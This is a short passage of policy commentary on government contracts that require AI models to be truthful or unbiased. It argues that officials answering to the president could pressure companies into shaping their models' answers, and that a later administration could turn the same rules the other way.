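Supporters are right that a buyer may demand accuracy, and outsiders can check a company's measurements of bias if it publishes its questions and methods. The weakness is that officials who answer to the president decide whether a model is truthful enough, including about claims the president has made. A company that could lose a contract has a reason to avoid answers those officials dislike, even if nobody tells it to. A later administration with the opposite politics could use the same words to demand different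 answers.
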